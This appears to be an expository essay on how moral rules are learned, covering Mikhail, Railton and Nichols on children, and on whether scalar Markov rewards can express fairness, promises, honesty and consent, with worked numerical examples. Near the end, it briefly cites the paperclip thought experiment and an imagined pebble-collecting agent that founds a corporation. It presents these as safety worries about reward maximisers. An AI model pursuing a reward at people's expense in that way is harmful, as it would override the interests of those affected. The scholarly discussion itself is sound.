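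Mikhail explains these verdicts by two legal rules that people follow but cannot state. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids deliberately making harmful contact with someone who has not consented. The principle of double effect permits an act with a bad side effect if the agent intends only the good effect, the good outweighs the bad, and no better option exists. Pushing the man is a battery used as a means to stop the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect.

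Mikhail argues that people's minds must contain rules for generating moral verdicts, because people can judge endless new cases. He also makes an argument from the poverty of the stimulus: children hear too little about intentions, means and side effects to have learned such rules, so at least part of the system is innate. He describes the evidence as inconclusive but as giving his hypothesis at least modest support.

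Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, finds the evidence for innate morality unpersuasive, even though people everywhere seem to have moral rules. Railton raises a different difficulty, which he traces to Hume. Before an infant can use an innate rule against battery, she must be able to tell an intention from an accident, a harm from a benefit, and one person from another, and she has to learn much of this from experience. If she can learn these distinctions through general learning, she may be able to learn the rule that way too. This argument shifts the burden of proof onto Mikhail, but it does not explain where the principle of double effect comes from.

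If a learner already has a moral grammar, as Mikhail proposes, rewards might only need to adjust it to local custom. A learner without one would have to infer the rules from the rewards. If a grader gives +1 for flipping the switch and −1 for pushing the man, the agent might learn not to use people as means, or merely not to touch them. Further cases could distinguish between these rules. Mikhail's argument relies on how few cases children get, but a machine can train on millions, so the argument does not rule out a machine learning the rules from rewards.

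### Railton's learning from prediction error

Railton thinks children learn morality with the same abilities they use to learn about objects and words. They start with a tendency to expect patterns to continue, some default trust in their senses and in adults, and an interest in what other people are doing. They constantly predict what will happen next, and they revise their picture of the world when there is a gap between what they expected and what happened, which is called a prediction error.

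Railton lists six features that moral theories share, so that he can say what would count as moral learning without choosing among them. Moral thinking is impartial, general and consistent. It does not rest on anyone's special authority, it guides thought and action, and it gives weight to harms and benefits for their own sake, whoever is affected.

Railton models impartiality on how a rat learns a maze. The rat's brain builds one map centred on the rat and another that does not depend on where the rat is. When the rat rests, its brain replays routes through the maze and begins to construct shortcuts the rat has never taken. Railton suggests that infants map the people around them in a similar way, because they can predict adults better if they track how adults treat everyone. Even a child whom an adult currently favours needs to notice the favouritism, since favourites change.

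Some of the evidence comes from puppet shows in which one character struggles up a hill while another helps or hinders it. Railton reports that infants of about six months prefer the helper, and that at eight months they prefer a puppet that hinders a hinderer. But when Kelsey Lucca and colleagues later repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories, infants chose the helper only about half the time. This result casts less doubt on other evidence Railton cites, such as the finding that as children get older, they increasingly trust a stranger who has proved reliable over a familiar caregiver who has not.

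A learner can make prediction errors about far more than reward. Suppose a girl watches Ana promise Ben a turn on the swing and then walk off. The girl gains and loses nothing, so her reward is 0. But she expected Ana to stay, so she is surprised when Ana leaves, and she sees Ben protest and Ana look guilty. An agent that learned only from its own reward would learn nothing here, but one that also tried to predict what it observed could learn a lot about promises.

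Language models learn in the second way when they train on text. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) points out that such systems pick up grammatical structure with fairly general methods, and asks whether similar methods could find the ethically relevant structure in human interactions. He does not think finding it requires human feelings, just as a machine might translate a line of French poetry about the snows of yesteryear very well without feeling nostalgia.

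Railton's account is weakest on motivation, because a swindler also benefits from an accurate understanding of what helps and hurts people. Railton replies that Machiavellian people can exploit a community of trusting inquirers but could not build one, so an intelligence that lacked ethical sensitivity would be less capable overall. That may be true of communities, but a single agent could represent other people's interests perfectly and still give them no weight.

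### Nichols and the size principle

In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols starts from the ordinary fact that adults tell children what they have done wrong. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains that Nichols's learner needs no inborn moral rules, only the ability to represent rules and to reason statistically about examples. Nichols doubts that reinforcement plays the main part, remarking that only a sadistic parent would teach by reinforcement when she could just state the rule.

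Most people treat "don't break promises" as an act-based rule, which forbids them to break promises but does not require them to stop others from doing so. Children seem to draw this distinction, although adults rarely explain it. Nichols argues that they can infer it from the examples they hear.

Suppose a girl considers two rules. The narrow rule covers five kinds of violation, all of them ways of breaking her own promises. The wide rule covers the same five and another five, which are ways of letting someone else break a promise. She assumes that each example she hears is a random draw from the violations of whichever rule is in force, with every kind equally likely and repeats possible. Under the narrow rule, any particular example of her own promise-breaking has a probability of 1/5. Under the wide rule it has a probability of 1/10. If the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

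| Examples, all of her own promise-breaking | Probability under the narrow rule | Probability under the wide rule | Odds favouring the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 1/25 | 1/100 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 1/125 | 1/1,000 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 1/625 | 1/10,000 | 16 to 1 |

By Bayes' rule, she multiplies these odds by the odds she gave the two rules beforehand. If she thought them equally likely, the narrow rule now has a probability of 16/17, or about 94%. If she thought the wide rule four times as likely, the narrow rule still reaches 80%. This illustrates the size principle, by which hypotheses that cover fewer cases gain probability relative to wider ones with each example that fits both. A single scolding for letting her brother break a promise would rule out the narrow rule, which gives that example a probability of 0.

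May illustrates the principle with a friend who picks one of several dice, with between six and ten sides, and rolls it 12 times without getting more than 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

Nichols extends the idea to whole families of rules. A child who finds that one rule after another is act-based can form an "overhypothesis" that rules usually are, and then needs fewer examples to work out the scope of the next one. He explains the contrast between hitting and pyjamas by consensus. Agreement about a rule suggests that it holds everywhere, while disagreement suggests that it holds only locally. Similarly, an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month may discover from films that other people call it a summer month, and conclude that both are right about where they live.

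The result depends on how the examples arise. If the girl's mother comments only on what the girl herself does to keep or break promises, all four examples will concern the girl's own promises whichever rule her mother has in mind, and the odds will stay at 1 to 1. The girl would then have to learn from her mother's silence. Suppose her mother corrects half the violations she sees, and says nothing on four occasions when the girl stands by while someone else breaks a promise. The chance of those four silences is 1/16 under the wide rule and 1 under the narrow rule, which again gives odds of 16 to 1.

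Reward training resembles this second situation, because the agent's own behaviour largely determines which cases come up and the grader scores whatever happens. Four penalties for breaking promises are equally likely under both rules, so they are not evidence about the rule's scope. The agent can discover that the rule is narrow only if it stands by while someone else breaks a promise and is not penalised. Rewards can provide this evidence if such cases occur in training. If they never do, an ordinary training procedure will not apply the size principle to fill the gap, because it adjusts the agent to fit the scores without considering how the examples were selected.

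May thinks that Nichols underrates reinforcement. Parents forbid lying but seldom list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are tolerable partly because nobody punishes them for telling one and partly because being told one hardly hurts. May also points out that many familiar wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays, so a theory must explain how children learn wide rules as well as narrow ones. Nichols can explain how they learn wide rules if they hear suitable examples.

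A more serious limitation is that the evidence consists of other people's verdicts. The size principle can make it rational to conclude that a community forbids stealing only from its own members, but this does not show that the rule is good. May doubts that statistical learning can explain why many Americans changed their minds about gay people within a few decades. He suggests that a larger factor was that people discovered that a child or friend they loved was gay and could not reconcile this with their beliefs.

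### Learning how much other people count

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a mathematical model that includes this kind of change. Their learner has to work out how to weigh the interests of different people, including people it has never met. In the model, a person chooses between actions by their utility:

U = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × (a₁ × welfare of person 1 + a₂ × welfare of person 2 + …)

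Here c, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures concern for others in general, and each a is the weight given to a particular person. Six principles determine these weights by assigning importance to oneself, one's kin, one's group, all people, people with whom one exchanges favours, and members of a wider cooperative community. A personal attachment can add to a person's weight.

For example, a woman might give a weight of 0.5 to herself, so c is also 0.5, and 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her group and 0.1 to all people. Her sister falls under the last three principles, whose weights add up to 0.5. A foreigner gets only 0.1. A favour would lower the woman's welfare by 2 units and raise the other person's by 10. For her sister, the utility is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, which is better than the 0 she gets by doing nothing. For the foreigner, it is −1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = −0.5, so she will probably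 decline.

An observer can use the same calculation to infer the woman's weights from her actions. If she helps the foreigner, and the observer knows that c is 0.5, her weight for the foreigner is probably above 0.2. The observer can then raise his estimate of how much she cares about people in general and predict how she will treat other foreigners. He also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so he can use what he learns about her to estimate her neighbours' weights.

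Learners can know other people's values without adopting them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose two processes by which learners decide how much weight to give different people. In external alignment, a child moves her weights towards those of the people she values, beginning with a caregiver she is already attached to. In internal alignment, she changes her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. For example, a homophobic father who learns that his son is gay may start to give more weight to everyone, because his son counts for much less under his old principles than he does in his father's feelings. The father could also make an exception for his son, or love him less.

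One set of simulations modeled a society of 20 agents who cared mostly about kin and their own group. Impartial principles predominated after three generations when 25% of agents in each generation became attached to someone new, chosen at random, but little changed when only 5% did. The shift was much slower when agents formed attachments mainly to those they already met often, and it did not occur when the researchers switched off internal alignment. These results follow from the model's assumptions and do not show that societies have changed in this way.

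The utility in this model is a single number, but it can depend mostly on other people's welfare, so a scalar does not have to represent self-interest. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues still reject the idea that children learn morality by repeating whatever earned a reward, because habits tied to particular acts would not tell them what to do in new situations. They treat punishment as evidence of what the punisher values. A scolding from a stranger may be as unpleasant as one from a loved parent, but the child has more reason to adopt the parent's values. An agent could learn from a scalar reward in the same way if it inferred its grader's values from the score. Standard reward training does not include that inference, nor does it give the agent an initial attachment like the child's to the parent.

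The model also leaves out much of what makes a promise binding. The man in the earlier example who promised to burn his dead friend's notebook might give his friend's welfare a very large weight. But if burning the notebook makes no difference to that welfare, the weight is multiplied by zero and gives him no reason to burn it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave rules that forbid an action regardless of its consequences to other researchers.

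### Whether there is a pattern to learn

All these learners generalise from cases they have met to cases they have not. Some philosophers doubt that moral concepts follow a pattern that would make this straightforward. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that no set of rules captures what a virtuous person knows, a claim known as uncodifiability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, he compared moral knowledge to perception. In his view, a kind person sees what a situation calls for without deducing it from a principle.

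A stronger claim is that moral concepts are "shapeless", which Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defines as the thesis that the actions a moral concept applies to have no natural feature in common. For example, a blow, a joke, a silence and a truthful remark can all be cruel, and it is hard to say what such cruel acts have in common without using a word like "cruel".

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue against shapelessness, the view that right acts have no descriptive pattern in common. In their example, we judge an act wrong when we learn that it broke a promise, change our minds when we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and return to our first verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each change comes from learning a descriptive fact, which we can state without moral terms. They also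 argue that we learn the word "right" from a finite number of cases and then apply it to new ones, which we could not do if right acts had no descriptive pattern in common. They conclude that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

To apply moral lessons to new cases, a learner has to expect some patterns more than others, as the learners described by Mikhail, Railton and Nichols do in their different ways. Suppose that situations differ in ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible situations, and that a teacher labels 100 of them right or wrong. Each way of labelling the other 924 with a given situation marked right has a counterpart that differs only in marking that situation wrong. If the learner treats all labellings as equally likely, the 100 labels therefore give it no evidence about any new situation.

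Opponents of moral principles are called particularists, and the best known is Jonathan Dancy. In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, Dancy (1999) replies that we can learn moral concepts from instances even if they lack the sort of similarity his critics require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* compares moral concepts with the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four", "the smoke rose higher and higher" and "And what do you think you are doing?" A competent speaker handles new uses easily, although the uses have no common core. An experienced moral judge might similarly know the range of differences that cruelty can make.

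Jackson, Pettit and Smith could accept most of this and say that a messy range of uses is still a pattern. The disagreement would then be partly about what counts as a pattern. It becomes more than verbal if only those who share certain concerns can see the pattern, as McDowell's comparison with perception suggests. A learner without those concerns could match every verdict so far and still get the next case wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics want an argument for the strongest version of shapelessness, on which moral concepts have no descriptive pattern at all, because the things a word applies to could share a pattern that is not part of the word's meaning.

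Uncodifiability makes it hard for a designer to write a formula that rewards kindness. It is less of a problem if people with good judgement score the agent's actions, because neither they nor the agent needs a rule that anyone can state. Dancy has suggested that neural networks may help to explain how we classify situations without principles. But people can score only a limited number of actions, and a network may judge new ones differently from the way they would. For example, a network trained only on cruel blows and insults might not recognise when a silence is cruel.

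## What a single reward number can and cannot express

People with good judgement can score an agent's actions without stating a rule, but standard reinforcement learning requires them to give each judgement as one number. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. If this holds for moral goals, some reward function favours exactly the fair or honest behaviour we want, although an agent trained on it might still not learn the concept. If the hypothesis doesn't hold for them, even a perfect learner could go wrong, because every possible reward function would misrank some of its options.

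### Taking turns with a television

Abel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on three kinds of task. A designer might sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She might rank policies, for example by putting robots that keep promises first, robots that break them and apologise second, and robots that break them and say nothing last. Or she might rank whole histories of a fixed length, for example by putting one in which the robot asks before borrowing the car above one in which it borrows the car and asks later. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

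One of their examples has only two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot in a shared house decides who gets the television, once in the morning and once in the evening. Ana and Ben both want it, and either order is fair if each gets one turn. The state records only the time of day. Let a and b be the rewards for giving Ana or Ben the morning turn, and c and d the (already discounted) rewards for giving Ana or Ben the evening turn.

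| Policy | Fair? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | Yes | a + d |
| Ben, then Ana | Yes | b + c |
| Ana both times | No | a + c |
| Ben both times | No | b + d |

The returns of the two fair policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unfair ones. If both fair policies earn 10, the unfair ones average 10, so at least one of them earns 10 or more. Because the two sums are always equal, no choice of rewards makes both fair policies earn more than both unfair ones.

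The designer can still get fair behaviour by rewarding one timetable, with +1 for giving Ana the morning and +1 for giving Ben the evening. But this reward favours that timetable rather than fairness, since the opposite timetable is just as fair and earns 0, while the unfair policies earn 1 each.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact proportions matter little for moral norms, which are not random sets, but the trend is more relevant because people can satisfy a norm such as fairness in very different ways.

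Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none, but it needs a full description of the environment. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

### The axioms behind a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them. They then work out which conditions those preferences must meet for a reward to express them. Four of the conditions come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Bowling and colleagues add the fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. People hold moral views that conflict with each of them:

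| Condition | What it requires | A conflicting moral view |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy are sometimes impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A slightly milder but much longer pain is always worse, yet a very long mild headache is not worse than torture |
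| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better | It is equally good for either child to get the only toy, but better to toss a coin for it |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No benefit justifies any risk of lying |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories can shrink the difference between them but not reverse it | Who should get the television this evening depends on who had it this morning |

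Preferences that meet the first four conditions give every history a single number, its utility, and the average utility ranks the gambles. A designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it brings. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened before, so it might not be Markov. The fifth condition removes this dependence. If t is a first step and A and B are two ways of continuing, it requires

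u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where u is utility and γ(t), the discount for that step, lies between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can express a set of preferences if and only if they meet all five conditions.

The television case violates the fifth axiom. It is better for Ben to have the evening if Ana had the morning, but better for Ana to have it if Ben did. No γ(t) between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference in this way. Bowling and colleagues note that a richer state fixes the problem, and they cite a simple procedure for building one that Abel and others published in 2022. If the state records who had the morning, the designer can give +1 in the evening for choosing the person who did not, and both fair policies then earn the highest total reward.

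Promises have the same structure. Giving Ben the last concert ticket is right if the robot promised it to Ben and wrong if it promised it to Carla, so the state has to record the promise. Recording every event is impractical, since ten possible events at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ possible histories. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed a compact alternative called a reward machine, which moves between a few memory states as events occur. For a promise, the states might be "none made", "outstanding", "kept" and "released".

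Adding memory therefore resolves the formal objection, but the designer who builds the record has to decide which words count as making a promise and which count as releasing the robot from it. The designer needs the concept of a promise to do this, and much of what the reward expresses comes from the record rather than the number.

A designer can handle the coin toss similarly, by treating "Ben got the toy after a fair toss" and "Ben got the toy because his mother chose him" as different outcomes. However, the more freely designers redescribe outcomes, the less the axioms rule out, which makes the reward hypothesis easier to defend but less informative.

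### The worst off, the gamble and the right to refuse

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a stricter standard that requires a reward to rank every policy correctly. They point out that a designer can always find a reward that makes a given deterministic policy optimal, if that policy chooses actions based only on the current state. But learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so it also matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones.

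When an agent has several objectives, each with its own reward, a single Markov reward can replace the separate ones only if the designer's way of combining them amounts to a weighted sum. This result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that under certain conditions a group's welfare must be a weighted sum of its members' welfare.

This excludes the view that we should prioritize whoever is worst off. Suppose a care robot can devote itself to Ana, devote itself to Ben, or divide its time between them, which is less efficient.

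| Policy | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Equal weights | Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve Ana | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Serve Ben | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Divide its time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who cares most about the worst off would have the robot divide its time, but no weights make that policy the best. Tossing a coin between Ana and Ben would give each of them 5 on average, which is more than the 4 each would get if the robot divided its time, but the toss would always leave one of them with nothing.

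Risk raises a related problem, because the expected return is an average. A mountain rescue robot might have to choose between a plan that is certain to save five people and one with an even chance of saving eleven or nobody. The gamble saves 5.5 people on average. A designer who thinks it wrong to gamble with lives this way could reward the square root of the number saved, so that the safe plan scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66.

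This works for a single rescue, but the designer might want the total return over a whole season to be the square root of the number of people saved. Skalse and Abate prove that, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to another reward's return across every possible history. Whether a gamble is worthwhile would depend on how many people the robot had already saved, which the state might not record. Bowling and colleagues handle a similar case by adding the missing history to the state.

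The last group, which Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, concerns what is possible as well as what happens. Their example is the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. Keeping another person able to refuse is a moral task of the same kind. Suppose a robot offers an elderly man a bath every evening, and he accepts each time. In one house he can reach a button that stops the robot, and in another he can't. The offers, answers and baths are the same in both houses, but he could have stopped a bath only in the first. A penalty for ignoring his refusals would not distinguish the two houses, because he never refuses.

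In a house the designer knows well, she can reward the robot for keeping the button within reach. Skalse and Abate prove that in any one known environment, an ordinary reward can produce the same ranking as a modal one. But unless the modal task is trivial, no single ordinary reward can do so in every environment. In the next house the man may rely on a telephone or a neighbour to stop the robot, so the designer would have to work out again which situations leave him free to refuse. A human grader who understood each house could still give suitable scores, but the grader would be the one who knew what counts as being free to refuse. A robot trained in only one house might learn to keep a button within reach without learning to keep the man free to refuse.

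### How large a penalty honesty needs

If honesty has lexical priority over usefulness, no gain in usefulness makes up for any increase in lying. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward cannot reproduce this ranking unless the two objectives are equivalent or opposite. A large penalty for lying can come close, and we can calculate how large it must be.

Suppose a robot's policies differ in ordinary return by at most 10. Suppose also that if two policies have different chances of lying, the chances differ by at least 0.001. The designer subtracts a penalty P whenever the robot lies, at most once per attempt:

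value = ordinary return − P × chance of lying

The more honest of two policies earns at most 10 less in ordinary return, and its expected penalty is lower by at least 0.001 × P, so it has the higher value whenever P is above 10,000.

Now suppose two policies can differ in their chance of lying by only 0.0001. A penalty just above 10,000 lowers the less honest policy's expected total by about 1 relative to the other's. If that policy earns 10 more in ordinary return, its total is still about 9 higher, so the designer needs a penalty above 100,000 to rank the more honest policy first. If the robot can choose randomly between actions, so that its chance of lying can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, there may be no smallest difference, in which case no finite penalty will rank every pair of policies correctly.

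The continuity axiom rules out lexical priority for honesty because it requires that some small enough risk of lying be worth taking for a better outcome. Suppose a job done honestly is worth 10, an honest failure is worth 0, and lying carries a penalty of 10,000, so that a job done by lying is worth 10 − 10,000 = −9,990. A gamble with a 0.999 chance of honest success and a 0.001 chance of a lie is then worth 9.99 − 9.99 = 0, the same as an honest failure. With this penalty, a one-in-a-thousand risk of lying is worth taking for any return above 10, whereas lexical priority would forbid that risk whatever the return.

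The same arithmetic applies to rewards with no moral purpose. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a search agent gets a score from 0 to 1 for its answer and a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding evidence. A perfect answer always earns more than a worthless one, but an answer that scores 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75, which is more than an answer that scores 0.7 with no bonus.

In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar add an ethical reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the reward for the agent's own task. They prove that if at least one policy fully meets the ethical objective, a large enough w ensures that every optimal policy meets it too, while doing as well at the agent's task as the ethical objective allows. The proof relies on there being finitely many deterministic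 policies in a finite environment. Each unethical one stops being optimal once w passes some threshold, so a weight above the highest threshold rules them all out.

In one example, rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can push the rubbish aside without regard for a passer-by, take care not to hit the passer-by, or put the rubbish in a bin.

| Policy | Own return | Ethical return | Total, w = 0.5 | Total, w = 0.71 | Total, w = 1 |
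|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the passer-by | 4.67 | −5 | 2.17 | 1.12 | −0.33 |
| Avoid the passer-by | 1.43 | 1.2 | 2.03 | 2.28 | 2.63 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | 1.79 | 2.29 | 2.99 |

Using the bin becomes the best policy when 0.59 + 2.4w is greater than 1.43 + 1.2w, which is true for any w above 0.7. An agent trained with a weight of 0.71 did learn to use the bin. At that weight, however, using the bin scores only about 0.01 higher than merely avoiding the passer-by, so in a harder environment a learner that narrowly missed the best policy might learn only to avoid the passer-by. A larger weight would widen the gap.

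This guarantee is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because it covers only the best policy, not the whole ranking. Suppose one robot never lies and earns 0, while another earns 10 with a 0.0001 chance of lying. With a penalty of 10,000 for lying, the first robot's policy is worth 0 and the second's is worth 9, although lexical priority would rank the first higher. A reward that misranks this pair could still make a third policy, both honest and industrious, the best of all.

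Preferring the industrious robot may not be a mistake, though. If any risk of lying outweighed every benefit, a robot would do best never to communicate, and the duty not to lie does not seem to require that. Ross also suggests that a promise makes a benefit n times as binding, which treats a duty as a weight that a penalty can represent. The limited ability of a scalar reward to express lexical priority is therefore a serious problem for absolute prohibitions, but much less of one for duties that enough good can outweigh.

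### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Moral philosophers face a problem like the reward designer's when they consequentialise a moral theory, which means restating it as an instruction to bring about the best outcome according to some ranking. The obvious ranking for promises, in which fewer broken promises are better, doesn't capture the duty to keep them. Under that ranking, Ana should break her promise if doing so would stop two strangers from breaking theirs, and most people who believe in that duty would disagree.

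In 1993, James Dreier proposed that the ranking could differ from person to person. Ana can rank her own broken promise as worse than two broken by strangers, while each stranger does the same for their own. Douglas Portmore has argued that, with rankings like these, every plausible moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. He finds this attractive because it preserves both common moral judgements and the idea that it cannot be wrong to bring about the outcome one has most reason to want.

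A reward function can easily be relative to the agent in this way, because a designer can penalise a robot only for the promises it breaks itself. But the return adds up penalties over time. If each broken promise carries a penalty of 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the robot will break one promise today, for a penalty of 10, to avoid breaking two tomorrow, for a discounted penalty of 0.9 × 20 = 18. Many defenders of the duty would reject that trade too. The designer could prevent it by ending each attempt at the first broken promise. The robot would then keep today's promise, because the discounted penalty for waiting would be at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. Philosophers can make a similar adjustment by letting the ranking depend on the time as well as the person.

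Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some moral theories still cannot be recast as consequentialist. Brown counts a theory as consequentialist only if it gives everyone the same ranking of outcomes, which rules out Dreier's agent-relative rankings. Brown also excludes theories with moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong, because some outcome is always at least as good as the others. Rewards have the same limitation. Suppose a woman has promised the same evening to two friends, and we think she does wrong whichever one she visits. A designer can assign −5 to visiting either friend and to staying home, but the policy with the highest reward will still include one of these acts.

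A reward could easily capture a moral concept if matching the concept's verdicts were enough. A designer could write down what a dutiful agent would do in each state, then give +1 for doing it and 0 for anything else. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) accept in *Reward is enough* that a suitably chosen reward can in principle encode any behaviour. But the designer's reward is only a list of verdicts in numerical form, and someone has to know the verdicts before writing it.

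Critics of consequentialising also object that it gets explanations backwards. The man in the earlier example should burn his dead friend's notebook because he promised to. A ranking puts the burnt notebook above the unburnt one only because of the promise, so it cannot explain why the promise matters. This is a good objection to consequentialising as an account of what makes acts right, but it is less damaging to reward as a teaching method, since an agent can learn something from a signal that doesn't explain it.

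The greater difficulty for a learner is that training shows it the reward in only a few cases, even if the reward function matches the correct verdict in every possible case. Those few may not include the unusual cases in which keeping a promise differs from pleasing the person it was made to.

### One number and many reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik examine which parts of a reinforcement learner moral terms can describe. They consider deontic and evaluative terms, as well as terms of fittingness, such as "appropriate" and "justified", which describe whether a response is correct. They also consider reasons, the facts that count for or against an act. For the sake of the analysis, they assume a reward function that represents moral value.

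| Part of the learner | Required or forbidden | Good or bad | Fitting or unfitting | Reason for or against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An action in a given state | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A reward | No | Yes | No | Yes, with difficulty |

For example, the courier robot's first three moves each earn −1, so each is bad on its own. But they are part of the best policy, so they are also right, and choosing them is fitting.

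Fittingness may need more than this table suggests, because it can depend on motive. A policy specifies only which action an agent takes in each state, so the sincere donor and the vain donor from the earlier example could have the same policy.

A reward can be a reason only in a limited sense. An act usually has several reasons for and against it, but a reward gives a single total. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that they are just numbers to add up. They therefore object that a single number can represent only one respect in which an act is good or bad.

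A woman who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a child drowning. She should save the child, but the promise still counts for something, which explains why she feels she owes her friend an apology. If a grader awards 100 for the rescue and subtracts 5 for the missed dinner, an agent that receives only the total of 95 cannot tell that a broken promise was part of it.

By comparing many cases, however, an agent might learn how much each reason contributes to the total. If a rescue earns 100 on its own and 95 when it means missing a promised dinner, then breaking the promise lowers the reward by 5. Knoks and Slavkovik's objection therefore applies more strongly to a single score than to a whole course of training. An agent trained on enough varied totals could learn to represent several kinds of reason, though its training may not include the cases it needs.

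A vector reward, a list of separate numbers, would give the agent both parts of the score, as (100, −5). Knoks and Slavkovik think this fits moral thinking better. They discuss a later version of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' approach that has a separate reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed order. They object that the order should depend on the situation. A child's life matters more than a dinner, but a promise may matter more than a small treat for a child. The ranking also includes the agent's own success as an ethical value and can place it above other values. They regard success as self-interest, so they think such an agent would sometimes learn to put its own interests ahead of morality.

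### Thresholds and averages

Separate rewards also let a designer set a minimum for each. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that two rewards with minimums can solve Abel and colleagues' two-state problem without extra memory. In the television case, one reward counts Ana's turns and the other counts Ben's, and a policy is acceptable if both totals are at least 1, which is true of only the two fair policies.

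Miura proves that, for any set of acceptable deterministic policies, some set of rewards and thresholds can pick it out, as long as the designer does not try to distinguish policies that lead to the same behaviour. The proof allows a separate reward for each unacceptable policy. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, so this could mean hundreds of rewards, each ruling out one policy. Fairness needs only two thresholds here because the designer already knows to count turns.

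Thresholds on averages can also permit surprising gambles. Suppose a robot must maximise expected benefit while keeping expected harm at or below 1. This rule forbids a drastic plan with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, but allows a mild plan with a benefit of 4 and a harm of 1. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin and carries out its plan only on heads. The drastic plan then has an expected benefit of 5 and an expected harm of 1, while the mild plan has 2 and 0.5. Both plans meet the limit, so the rule favours the drastic one for its higher expected benefit.

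Mixing both plans with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that constrained objectives do not always count as goals in their sense. Someone who thinks the drastic plan is wrong could reply that the limit should apply to what the robot actually does to people, not to an average over coin tosses.

### Whether reward is enough

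Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, defend a bolder hypothesis than Sutton's own. They propose that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it, even if the reward isn't defined in terms of those abilities. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger in a forest has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would need to recognise dirty utensils, understand language and persuade children to make less mess.

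Peter Vamplew and several collaborators replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), which points out that by reward Silver and colleagues explicitly mean a single number. Silver and colleagues hold that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a general method based on it is preferable to methods specialised for handling several objectives. In a shorter essay, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object that the best compromise may be one that no weighted sum selects, as with the care robot that divided its time. They also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble and eventually founds a corporation to collect them, which reminds Vamplew and colleagues of the well-known thought experiment in which a machine harms everyone in its pursuit of paperclips.

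Their other main argument is that an agent that learns only a single total reward cannot adapt immediately when priorities change. Suppose a household robot can follow a thorough policy that scores 8 for tidiness and 2 for privacy, or a discreet one that scores 5 and 6. With weights of 0.7 for tidiness and 0.3 for privacy, the thorough policy is better, by 6.2 to 5.3. After a burglary, the owner changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the discreet policy better, by 5.6 to 4.4. A robot that has learned both scores for each policy can calculate the new totals and switch at once, but one that has learned only the old totals cannot, so it has to learn from the new reward.

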